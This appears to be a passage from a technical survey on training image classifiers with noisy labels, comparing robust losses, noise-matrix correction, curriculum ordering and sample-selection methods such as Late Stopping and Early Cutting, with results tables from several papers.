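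A small set of trusted labels can provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, set aside 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR images with clean labels and used them to train a small network that corrects noisy labels. In each round, the new training label is a weighted average of the original label and all the corrections so far, with weights that minimise the loss on the clean images. With ideal weights, the average can't have a higher expected loss than the best single correction, because that correction could be given all the weight. Weights estimated from a small clean sample only approximate the ideal ones.

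### Robust losses

Robust losses reduce the influence of wrong labels without identifying them. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the label. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability affect training most. An alternative is the absolute error, $1-p$, which never exceeds 1.

Absolute error has a convenient property. Over $K$ classes, the losses always add up to $K-1$, whatever the network predicts. Let $\ell_y$ be the loss on the true label. If random noise replaces the label with probability $\delta$, the expected loss is

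$$(1-\delta)\,\ell_y + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\,(K-1-\ell_y) = \Big(1 - \frac{\delta K}{K-1}\Big)\,\ell_y + \delta$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is $0.56\,\ell_y + 0.4$. The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the network that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one.

The drawback is slow learning. The push on the labelled class falls from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, so a label with a probability of 1% has about a hundredth of its former effect. This helps if the label is wrong, but the network also learns little from hard examples with correct labels. Generalised cross-entropy is a popular compromise between the two losses.

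The calculation also requires the errors to be spread evenly over the other classes. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy reached 87.1% accuracy at 40% random noise, compared with 81.9% for plain training, but at 40% class-dependent noise it reached only 76.7%, compared with 80.1%.

### Correction by a noise matrix

If the errors depend only on the true class, an engineer can estimate how often each class gets each label and build those rates into training. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example of class $i$ has the label $j$. One standard method, forward correction, converts the network's prediction for the true class into a prediction for the noisy label,

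$$\tilde p_j = \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i$$

and computes the loss on $\tilde p$. If 20% of planes have the label "ship", a network that is certain it sees a plane now expects "ship" 20% of the time. It no longer has to change its mind to explain those labels.

This correction goes wrong when the errors depend on the example. Suppose the 20% of planes labelled "ship" are exactly the ones over the sea, and that real ships are always labelled correctly. The matrix has one row for all planes, with 80% "plane" and 20% "ship". For a plane over the sea, predicting "plane" gives a corrected loss of $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, while predicting "ship" gives a loss of zero. Training therefore favours the wrong answer for these planes, even though every entry in the matrix is accurate.

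Avoiding this would take a separate matrix for every example, and one label is far too little to estimate a matrix from. Even one matrix for the whole dataset can be hard to estimate if there are many classes. The matrix for CIFAR-100 has 10,000 entries. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on that dataset with 20% random noise, forward correction reached only 39.2% accuracy, while plain training reached 58.7%.

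### How the ranking changes with the kind of error

Researchers usually test on artificial label noise. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) gives the standard class-dependent version for CIFAR-10, which relabels some trucks as cars, birds as planes and deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels. This affects only five of the ten classes, so "40% noise" means about 20% of all labels are wrong.

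Studies of human labeling errors usually use labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced these labels. According to *SelectMix* (2025), 40.2% of the ones for CIFAR-100 are wrong.

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) tests robust losses on random, class-dependent and human noise. Here are the CIFAR-100 accuracies at the end of training for its proposed loss, NCE+VSL, and for an existing method, OGC:

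| | Clean labels | 40% random | About 40% human | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE+VSL | 72.5% | 65.5% | 58.6% | 46.6% |
| OGC | 68.0% | 57.2% | 53.3% | 37.6% |

The two methods rank in the same order under each type of noise, but the loss in accuracy varies. For NCE+VSL, random errors lower accuracy by 7 percentage points, human errors by 14 and class-dependent errors by 26. The difference is probably due to how concentrated the errors are. Random noise spreads them over 99 wrong classes, with about 0.4% of the labels in each, while class-dependent noise puts them all in one similar class, which ends up with 40% of the labels against 60% for the true class. Human errors probably fall in between.

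Among methods that select examples, the ranking itself can reverse. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares eight methods on photographs of skin lesions, using features from DINOv2. Accuracy here is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones:

| | 40% random | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Early-learning regularisation | 55.6% | 53.3% |
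| CUFIT (selects by agreement between predictions) | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching | 50.5% | 35.1% |

Early-learning regularisation ranked first under random noise. Under class-dependent noise, CUFIT ranked first and Co-teaching dropped to last, well below plain training. The paper attributes this drop to the combination of class-dependent noise and unequal class sizes. Ji and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, support this explanation. With 40% class-dependent noise, Co-teaching scored 79.2%, slightly ahead of plain training at 75.9%.

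Instance-dependent noise changes the order again. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on medical images. These are accuracies on tissue samples with 50% noise, first at the best epoch and then averaged over the last few:

| | Random: best | Random: last | Instance-dependent: best | Instance-dependent: last |
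|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.8% | 52.3% | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| Noise matrix (VolMinNet) | 93.0% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 54.0% |
| Robust loss (SCE) | 94.6% | 58.8% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 82.8% | 91.9% | 86.5% |

Under random noise, plain training does as well as Co-teaching if it stops at the right epoch. That epoch is fairly easy to find, since choosing it by accuracy on a noisy validation set still gave 93.0%. This strongly supports the two-stage theory. Under instance-dependent noise, stopping early is not enough. Co-teaching leads plain training by 15 points, and using the noise matrix adds almost nothing.

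This noise is milder than it sounds, though. Ma and colleagues let a trained model choose the wrong label for each image, but they drew the image's chance of getting that label at random, regardless of what the image shows. So no group of images is consistently mislabeled the way the planes over the sea are.

The gains are smaller when all the labels come from models, which is closer to self-training. Islam and colleagues used CIFAR-10 labels from imperfect classifiers, and 48% of the labels were wrong. Plain training reached 63.3% accuracy, Co-teaching 65.8% and DivideMix only 57.8%. DivideMix was also 15 points behind plain training when just 11% of the labels were wrong. This is so far from its usual results that the training setup may be partly responsible.

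DivideMix did much better on Clothing1M, a collection of a million shopping photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. About 38.5% of those labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues list accuracies of 69.1% for plain training, 69.8% for forward correction, 72.9% for early-learning regularisation and 74.8% for DivideMix.

Real-world label errors are sometimes easier to cope with than artificial ones. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text classification benchmark, an ordinary model generalised much better with real-world errors than with artificial ones at the same rate. But many of the methods designed to handle label errors helped only with the artificial ones.

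## An experiment with over 25,000 models on easy-first ordering

The methods in the previous section reject, replace or outvote suspicious labels. A simpler idea is to leave the labels alone and train on the easy examples first. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image networks to find out when this helps. Easy-first ordering made no measurable difference with clean labels and plenty of training, but it helped when training was very short or many labels were wrong. In the noisy runs, though, the best schedules often worked by leaving out the examples with wrong labels.

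### Scores, pacing and order

Each curriculum in the experiment combines three choices:

- **A scoring function** gives every example a difficulty score before training starts.
- **A pacing function** $g(t)$ sets how many examples the network can draw on at step $t$.
- **An order** determines which examples those are. Easy-first takes the $g(t)$ examples with the lowest scores, and hard-first takes those with the highest. Random order shuffles the examples once and takes the first $g(t)$ of them.

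Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared three scores for ordering examples: the loss, the epoch at which a network learns the example, and the c-score, or consistency score. The c-score reflects how well networks predict an example's label when they haven't trained on that example. To estimate it, they split the data into four parts, trained a new network on three of them, and recorded its loss on the fourth.

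These scores mostly agreed. On CIFAR-10, the losses of two network designs after 10 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The exception was one network's loss after 200 epochs, which had a correlation of at most 0.10 with every other score. By then the network had probably memorised the whole training set, so its loss was close to zero on both easy and hard examples. The main experiments all use the c-score, which avoids this problem because it scores each example using networks that didn't train on it.

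A pacing function has two settings. It starts with a fraction $b$ of the $N$ examples and reaches the full dataset after a fraction $a$ of the $T$ training steps. For three of the six families tested, the size of the pool is

$$g(t) = N \cdot \min\Big\{1,\; b + (1-b)\Big(\frac{t}{aT}\Big)^{p}\Big\}$$

with $p$ equal to 1/2, 1 or 2. With 45,000 photographs, $b = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$ and $p = 1$, the pool starts at 9,000, reaches 27,000 after 40% of training and includes everything after 80%. The other families are logarithmic, exponential and a single step, which stays at $bN$ until step $aT$ and then adds everything at once. Five values of $b$ and six of $a$ for each family make 180 pacing functions. One value of $a$ is 1.6, which means that training ends before the pool is complete.

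### Why the random order matters

Early in easy-first training, the examples are easier than in ordinary training, and there are fewer of them, so each one comes up more often. With a pool of 9,000 out of 45,000 photographs, the network trains on each photograph in the pool five times as often as usual. The random order keeps this repetition but removes the link with difficulty. If easy-first training beats ordinary training but only ties with random order, the gain comes from the growing pool, not the difficulty ranking.

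Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained a ResNet-50 with every combination of pacing function and order, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 1,620 networks per dataset. Each network trained for 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes over the data.

The best of 180 settings will look good even if none of them improves accuracy. Suppose the accuracy of identical runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Averages of three runs then have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be almost half a point above the mean by chance. To allow for this, they also trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as a baseline.

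Many curricula beat the plain average of the ordinary networks, but none beat the fairer baseline by a statistically significant margin on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The three orders performed about equally well. A random order produced the highest average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. On FOOD101, which has 75,000 larger training photographs of food, no order gave a significant gain either. The version of the paper published in 2021 also tests the reverse schedule, which starts with all the data and gradually removes examples, but this didn't help either.

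One likely reason is that networks already learn easy examples first. Across 142 combinations of network design and training method, similar networks learned the CIFAR-10 photographs in a similar order without any curriculum. Imposing an easy-first order barely changed the order in which they learned, while a hard-first order made the network learn difficult photographs sooner.

### Very short training

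Easy-first ordering helped when Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur cut training to 1,760 steps (about five passes over the data) or 352 steps (one pass), and the gain was larger at 352 steps. There was no gain at 17,600 steps. Hard-first ordering didn't help at either of the two shorter lengths.

With 352 steps, random order also consistently beat ordinary training, so part of the gain there came from repeating a smaller set of photographs. Many of the best schedules kept the pool small for most of the run. Results on FOOD101 were similar with five passes, although that test used only 72 pacing functions.

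The saving in training time is smaller than it looks, because computing the scores also takes time. The procedure above trains four networks for 30 epochs, each on three quarters of the data, which takes as much compute as 90 passes over the full dataset. An engineer with only enough compute for one pass would need to get the scores from somewhere else.

### Wrong labels

The noisy runs used CIFAR-100 with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels randomly permuted, so the errors did not depend on the images. Easy-first ordering beat ordinary training and both other orders by a large margin at all four noise levels.

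At both 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules worked by effectively ignoring the wrong labels for the whole of training. A step function with $b = 0.8$ and $a = 1.6$ does this at 20% noise, because it uses only the easiest 80% of the examples and never adds the rest. At 60% noise, $b = 0.4$ does the same. An exponential schedule with $a = 1.6$ is almost identical, since by the end of training it has added only about 2% of the examples it left out at the start. At 40% noise, the matching value would be $b = 0.6$, which wasn't tested.

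So the strongest results for "easy examples first" show that selection helps by removing wrong labels, which is less surprising than a benefit from the order itself. These results also depend on a cut-off that matches the noise rate, and the experiment chose its schedules by accuracy on 5,000 validation photographs. Self-training usually starts from far fewer labels than that.

These results can carry over to self-training only if the difficulty score was computed from the corrupted labels. A score based on the clean labels would be useless in practice, because anyone who had those labels could train on them directly. The paper says only that the c-score had to be recomputed because the training data had changed, but the winning schedules leave little doubt that the new score used the corrupted labels. Random errors are unrelated to how difficult a photograph is, so a ranking based on clean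 labels would have spread them evenly from easy to hard, and no cut-off could have removed them.

The corrupted labels are enough because random errors give the scoring network no pattern to learn. Suppose the network gives a new photograph a 50% probability of belonging to its true class and divides the rest equally among the other 99 classes. A correct label then has a loss of 0.7 and a wrong one has a loss of 5.3. Now suppose a dataset also contains planes over the sea that are all labelled "ship". Three quarters of them are in the data used to train the scoring network, so it learns to call the remaining quarter ships as well:

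| Photograph held out of training | Label in the dataset | Scoring network's prediction | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane over land | Plane | Plane | Low |
| Plane over land | Frog (random error) | Plane | High |
| Plane over the sea | Ship (shared error) | Ship | Low |

An easy-first schedule would leave out the frog label but start training with the planes labelled as ships. Holding out an example prevents a network from memorising that example's wrong label, but not from learning the same error from other examples.

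The only test with naturally occurring errors used FOOD101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with noisy labels, and easy-first ordering did best there too. This is encouraging because real errors are probably less random than permuted ones, but the test used only one random seed and 72 pacing functions. It also didn't separate scattered errors from shared ones, so the gain could have come entirely from filtering out the scattered ones.

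### Why long training can erase the effect of order

In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) work out how the order of examples affects learning in a model simple enough to solve. A fixed linear classifier, the teacher, labels every example correctly, and another linear classifier, the student, learns from those labels. Half of the input features are irrelevant to the label. These irrelevant features vary a lot in hard examples and little or not at all in easy ones.

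Let $Q_r$ and $Q_i$ be the squared sizes of the student's weights on the relevant and irrelevant inputs, $T$ the squared size of the teacher's weights, and $R$ the overlap between the teacher's weights and the student's relevant ones. On examples whose irrelevant inputs have variance $\Delta$, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r + \Delta\, Q_i)}}\right)$$

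If the student's relevant weights point in the right direction but its irrelevant weights are just as large, it gets 100% of the examples with $\Delta = 0$ right but only 75% of those with $\Delta = 1$. Starting with easy examples helps because their irrelevant inputs are zero, so the student can learn the right direction for the relevant weights without adding to the irrelevant ones.

When the student uses each example only once, easy-first order speeds up learning, though the gain in final accuracy is modest. Hard-first order can do better if the initial weights are too large. When the student instead trains to convergence in each phase, the order has no effect, because the loss has a single minimum that depends only on the data in the last phase. Saglietti and colleagues restored a benefit by adding a penalty that ties the weights to those from the previous phase.

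This matches the image experiments quite well, which showed a gain after one or five passes and none after 100. But deep networks don't have a single minimum, so the theory can't be the whole explanation. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason. They use a two-layer network that needs at least four hidden units, one for each cluster in the data. With exactly four, an easy-first order helps the network find all the clusters from a wider range of starting weights. With many spare units, which modern image networks also have, some are likely to start close to each cluster anyway, and the benefit disappears.

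Recent studies disagree about whether ordering examples by difficulty helps overall. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares easy-to-hard training with a fixed mixture containing the same total amount of each difficulty. Their average scores could be similar, but easy-to-hard training did better on the hardest examples and the fixed mixture did better on the easiest. Hard-to-easy training often made results worse. Among language-model studies, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) finds the same shift in performance towards hard problems but better overall results from uniform mixing, and *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) finds no consistent advantage over random order. Models trained from easy to hard may do better on hard examples simply because they practised them last.

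### From trusted labels to the network's own

In all the image experiments above, the labels stay the same throughout training. Zhou, Wang and Bilmes (2021), in *Robust Curriculum Learning*, propose a method that starts with labels that are probably correct and then replaces the others with the network's predictions:

1. Train for 10 epochs on all the given labels.
2. For each photograph, keep a running average of the loss, $l_i$. Also keep a running average of the inconsistency, $c_i$, which measures how much the network's current prediction differs from its earlier predictions on altered copies of the photograph.
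3. Train mainly on photographs with a low loss, using the given labels.
4. Gradually move to photographs with a high loss and consistent predictions, using the network's predictions as pseudo-labels.
5. Return to step 3 with a larger sample, and repeat the cycle until there have been ten.

The probability of sampling photograph $i$ is

$$P_i = \lambda\,\frac{e^{\tau_1 l_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau_1 l_j}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\tau_2 c_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau_2 c_j}}$$

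Over each cycle, $\tau_1$ rises from −4 to 1, $\tau_2$ falls from 1 to −4, and $\lambda$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At the start, the first term makes a photograph with a loss of 0.2 about 55 times as likely to be chosen as one with a loss of 1.2. By the end, it makes the photograph with the higher loss 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other, and the second term strongly favours consistent predictions. A high loss combined with a stable prediction means that the network keeps predicting a different label from the given one. If the labelling errors are random, this is a good sign that the given label is wrong.

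With 80% random noise, the method reached 85.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier method in the comparison, MentorMix, had 81.0% and 41.2%. To see where the gain came from, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the accuracies under random noise, in a separate set of runs:

| | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
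|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.8% | 88.0% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Photographs chosen at random | 92.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% | 47.9% |
| No curriculum | 87.8% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 41.9% |
| Only slight distortions | 86.6% | 72.4% | 64.8% | 44.1% |

The "no curriculum" version trains on all the photographs in every epoch and alternates between the given labels and the pseudo-labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude from its low accuracy that the curriculum is essential. But the version in the second row removes only the selection of photographs by loss and consistency. It still shifts gradually from given labels to pseudo-labels within each cycle, so it plays much the same role as the random order in the larger experiment. On CIFAR-10 it recovers most of the gain, so the choice of photographs matters less there than the gradual shift and the growing sample. On CIFAR-100, choosing the photographs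 accounts for about half of the gain.

The last row replaces heavy distortions with simple crops and flips. As with FixMatch, this does serious damage.

Class-dependent noise did surprisingly little harm. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.3% when 40% of each class was relabelled as one similar class, compared with 74.6% under random noise at the same rate. Each class's wrong labels are all the same, but they fall on random photographs within the class, and 60% of similar photographs still have the correct label.

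Errors caused by a shared feature would be more dangerous. Zhou and colleagues expect a wrong pseudo-label to be unstable, because it contradicts the labels of other examples and further training soon changes it. But if every plane over the sea is labelled "ship", the labels don't contradict each other, and the method treats both the low loss in step 3 and the consistency in step 4 as evidence that the wrong label is correct.

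Order matters more when a model generates its own labels, because training on each batch influences the labels of the next. Suppose the first batch contains 100 planes over the sea labelled as ships, and the second contains 50 more that the model would initially have labelled "plane" with low confidence. If the labels of those 50 were fixed, training on the first batch couldn't change those labels. In self-training, the model may label them as ships too, making 150 wrong labels in total. Robust Curriculum Learning limits this risk by returning to the given labels at the start of every cycle, but in ordinary self-training the model can return only to the few hundred labels it started with.

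## Wrong labels that are learned first

Methods that filter or order examples by ease assume that the labels a network learns first are probably correct. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, studied mislabelled easy examples, whose wrong labels the network learns early in training. One of their examples is a photograph of a plane against a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". They found that these labels do more harm than wrong labels the network learns late, and methods that select examples learned early keep them.

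### Five groups of wrong labels

They started with CIFAR-10 and 40% instance-dependent noise, which gave 20,000 wrong labels and 30,000 correct ones. They trained a network on all 50,000 photographs and recorded each photograph's learning time, the first epoch at which the network had predicted the given label twice in a row. Then they sorted the wrongly labelled photographs by learning time, split them into five groups of 4,000, and added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled ones.

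The five training sets therefore had the same correct labels and the same noise rate, about 12%. Yuan and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on each. Test accuracy was lower with the groups that the first network had learned earlier, and lowest with the earliest group. The result was similar on CIFAR-100.

They also estimated how much individual training examples raise or lower a network's loss on clean held-out images, using a technique called influence functions. A positive score means harm:

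| 4,000 examples from each group | Mean influence | Median influence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels learned first | 4.96 | 4.48 |
| Wrong labels learned last | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Correct labels learned first | −2.22 | −1.89 |

By this estimate, one early-learned wrong label cancels the benefit of about two easy correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the harm to timing, arguing that wrong patterns enter the network at the start and become entangled with the correct ones. But their experiment varied which wrong labels were present, not when the network was trained on them, so the content of those labels could equally explain the harm. Another of their tests suggests that content matters. They first trained a network on only the 30,000 correct labels, then added each group of wrong ones. Although this network had already learned the correct patterns, it was again quickest to learn the groups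 that the original network had learned early. If content is the cause, training on these examples later wouldn't make them harmless.

### Closer to the wrong class

Yuan and colleagues then looked at where the mislabelled photographs lie in feature space, meaning the list of numbers a network computes for each photograph just before its final layer. They used CIFAR-10 with 20% instance-dependent noise and a network at epoch 10. For each wrong label, they calculated

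$$r = \frac{\text{distance to the centre of the wrong class}}{\text{distance to the centre of the true class}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the photograph lies closer to the class it was wrongly given.

| | Median $r$ | Closer to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled easy examples | 0.830 | 53.8% |
| Other wrong labels | 3.923 | 5.4% |

The contrast is large, partly because of how the easy group is defined. The group consists of photographs for which the early network already predicts the wrong label, and a network usually places a photograph near the class it predicts. The test with the network trained on correct labels is better evidence that these photographs resemble the wrong class.

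In *Late Stopping*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) made a more direct comparison. They took the photographs whose wrong labels their filter had failed to remove, corrected the labels, and measured the learning order again. On average, the photographs were about 22,300th in the learning order with the wrong labels and about 28,500th with the true ones, so the wrong labels were easier to learn. The noise was random, but among many random labels a few will fit the picture by chance.

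### How a wrong label becomes easy

The simplest reason a model learns a wrong label early is a background that two classes share. Besides the plane over the sea, Yuan and colleagues show a CIFAR-100 photograph that has an orange background and is wrongly labeled "orange", the fruit.

Backgrounds are one kind of shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies a class without defining it. In text, words can also be shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic complaint about terrible service that is wrongly labelled as a positive review. They suggest that a classifier could take its opening "Wow" as a sign of praise. They didn't test this, as all their experiments use images.

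Confusable subclasses are more dangerous because a whole group can be mislabelled together. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) relabelled every landed plane in CIFAR-10 as a car and left the flying planes alone. Only 2.7% of all labels were wrong, but the network memorised the wrong ones at the start of training, so stopping early couldn't prevent this. Bai and colleagues think such errors are common in real data. For example, an inexperienced labeller might call most Sphynx cats dogs because they have no whiskers.

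A biased labelled sample can produce the error even when every label is correct. If the few hundred photographs used to start self-training show planes only over land and ships only at sea, a network can classify all of them correctly by the colour of the background. Its first confident pseudo-labels will then include planes over the sea labelled as ships.

A related problem is that correct labels look hard when their class is rare in the sample. Ma and colleagues ran Co-teaching on skin-lesion images with 20% instance-dependent noise. For two of the rarer classes, correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Co-teaching discarded every correct label in those classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both.

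How early a network learns a label also depends on the training procedure. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that when every update uses the whole dataset, a network can learn even random wrong labels before correct ones, both on arithmetic problems and on handwritten digits. The effect weakens or disappears with small batches, which most image training uses.

### Late Stopping

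Late Stopping removes the labels that a network learns last. Stopping training early, the more common approach, protects against wrong labels but also prevents the network from learning hard examples with correct ones. Late Stopping lets training continue well into the stage where the network memorises errors, and uses the order of learning to decide what to keep:

1. Train a new network on the current dataset.
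2. Keep each example once the network has predicted its given label for $k$ epochs in a row.
3. Stop when only a small, preset share of the dataset remains unlearned, and discard that share.
4. Repeat with a new network until the total discarded matches the estimated noise rate.

Yuan and colleagues checked the ranking on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% noise. These are the shares of wrong labels at each end of the learning order:

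| | Random noise | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 learned | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| First 25,000 learned | 6.4% | 18.5% |
| Last 5,000 learned | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Late learning is a very reliable sign of a wrong label under both kinds of noise, but early learning is a much weaker sign of a correct one when errors depend on the image (instance-dependent noise). Under that noise, cutting the selection from the first 25,000 examples learned to the first 10,000 would discard 60% of the data and barely lower the proportion of wrong labels. Ranking by loss was worse, with 24.5% wrong labels among the first 10,000.

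The wrong labels that Late Stopping kept tended to belong to photographs that resemble a common type within the wrong class. Removing the hardest examples can't remove these, because they are among the easy ones.

### Early Cutting

Early Cutting, the method in the 2025 paper, uses the same selection by learning time and then rechecks the part that looks safest. With 40% noise, it works like this:

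1. Train on all the labels and keep the 84% of examples that the network learns first.
2. Take the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit, later than the epochs in which it learned the easy examples.
3. Run this later network on the earliest-learned two thirds of the kept examples.
4. Remove an example if it meets three conditions: its loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence is in the top 20%, and its input gradient is in the bottom 20%.
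5. Repeat for three rounds in total, which leaves about 60% of the data, and train a final network from scratch on what remains.

The input gradient measures how sensitive the network is to small changes in the pixels. High loss means the later network gives the label a low probability, and high confidence means it gives a different class a high probability. A small gradient suggests that this prediction is stable under small pixel changes.

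Here is how the first two conditions treat four photographs labelled "ship", with made-up predictions:

| Photograph | Later network's prediction | Loss on "ship" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ship | 98% ship | 0.02 | Keep |
| Unusual ship | 45% plane, 40% ship | 0.92 | Keep, because confidence is low |
| Plane over the sea, now recognised | 97% plane, 2% ship | 3.9 | Remove, if the gradient is small |
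| Plane over the sea, still mistaken | 97% ship | 0.03 | Keep |

Yuan and colleagues measured what step 4 adds on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise:

| Noise | Accuracy without the recheck | With it | Examples removed | Share of those with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.39% | 89.66% | 98 | 56% |
| Class-dependent, similar classes | 84.28% | 84.85% | 191 | 95% |
| Class-dependent, classes in pairs | 84.71% | 85.88% | 161 | 46% |
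| Instance-dependent | 83.12% | 84.31% | 300 | 91% |

The gains range from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They are smallest under random noise, as expected, but they don't otherwise follow the number of wrong labels removed. The recheck gained 1.2 points in the third row, where it removed about 74 wrong labels and 87 correct ones, but only 0.6 in the second, where it removed about 182 wrong labels. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

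The noise rate of the selected data is a poor guide to accuracy here. Under instance-dependent noise, small-loss selection reached 82.9% accuracy with 11.1% of its selected labels wrong, while Early Cutting reached 84.3% with 12.1% wrong. This fits the claim that some errors matter more than others, but the two methods also keep different correct examples, which could also explain the difference.

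In an ablation where the version without a recheck scored 83.12%, Yuan and colleagues dropped one part of it at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Early Cutting | 84.57% |
| Recheck all kept examples, not just the earliest | 84.12% |
| No confidence condition | 84.10% |
| No gradient condition | 84.07% |
| No loss condition | 82.36% |

Without the loss condition, the method does worse than with no recheck, because it removes examples on which the network is confident and stable whatever their label, and most of those labels are correct. Most of the improvement therefore comes from checking whether the network disagrees with the label, and the other conditions add about half a point each.

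The complete method does very well against its competitors. These are accuracies with 40% artificial noise, or with human labels from Mechanical Turk:

| | Plain training | Late Stopping | Early Cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 82.6% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 82.8% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, human (worst label per image) | 80.0% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 51.8% | 65.4% | 72.8% |
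| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 51.6% | 61.7% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-100, human | 54.5% | 57.3% | 66.5% |

These leads over Late Stopping are much larger than the gains from the recheck alone. The complete method also trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions and averages their weights over time, which may account for much of the difference.

Yuan and colleagues report that multiplying or dividing the thresholds by up to four changes accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is limited evidence that the choice of thresholds matters little, because they tested it under random noise, where the recheck itself gained only 0.3 points. They also warn that with very rare classes or very noisy labels, the method may wrongly remove hard examples that are correctly labelled.

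### Has the later network escaped the error?

Early Cutting works only if the later network no longer predicts the wrong label. This happens for some examples, since under instance-dependent noise, 274 of the 300 labels the method removed were wrong, far more than expected by chance.

That figure measures precision, though, not how many wrong labels the recheck missed. The noise rate in the selected data fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%, so over 3,000 of the roughly 27,000 selected photographs still had wrong labels. Many of these may be hard examples that the recheck wasn't meant to find, but the last row of the "ship" table above shows why others could survive. If the later network still predicts "ship", the label has a low loss and passes the recheck.

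The work on subclasses gives a harder test. Bai and colleagues built a 20-class dataset from CIFAR-100 in which each class has five subclasses, and gave one subclass per class the label of the next class, so that whales became fish. At a 20% noise rate, this covers the whole subclass. They compared the network's best test accuracy at any point in training with its accuracy after they retrained only the final layer on clean labels:

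| Labels | Best accuracy during training | Final layer retrained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| 20% random noise | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 20% instance-dependent noise | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| 20% wrong, one subclass per class | 68.5% | 81.7% |

With a mislabelled subclass, the best accuracy was about four fifths of the accuracy with correct labels. A network would score almost exactly that if it got every mislabelled subclass wrong and did as well as before on everything else. The network's predictions contained the error at every epoch, so using them to recheck the labels would probably leave the error in place.

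The long-trained network's features, taken from before the final layer, still held enough information to tell whales from fish, and a new final layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Bai and colleagues use these features in a method called NoiseCluster. It trains the network well past the usual stopping point, then groups the photographs within each labelled class by their features. It treats the largest group as correctly labelled and gives every other group the label of the class whose photographs have the closest features. The method doesn't require clean labels, but it fails if the mislabelled group is the largest in its class.

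*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds that large image networks reach their best test accuracy after they have fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Such a network may classify new photographs very well, but its loss on the training labels is close to zero, so the loss can no longer be used to identify the wrong ones. Early Cutting needs a point in training when the network has learned the true pattern but has not yet memorised the wrong labels, and there may be no such point for a mislabelled subclass.

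### Confidence that rises over time

Pan, Wei and Xie (2026), in *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, track how the network's confidence in each class changes during training. Their method only requires confidence in the true class to be rising, whereas Early Cutting requires the true class to already be the network's top prediction.

The idea comes from Pan, Wei and colleagues' *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025). They trained a network on human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which were wrong. On photographs of cats labelled "dog", the network's confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than its confidence in "dog" early in training. On hard photographs with correct labels, confidence in the given label rose fastest, even when the loss was as high as for a wrongly labelled photograph.

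To decide whether confidence in a class is rising, the 2026 method compares every epoch with every earlier one. With $x_j$ as the confidence after epoch $j$,

$$S = \sum_{k<j} \text{sgn}(x_j - x_k)$$

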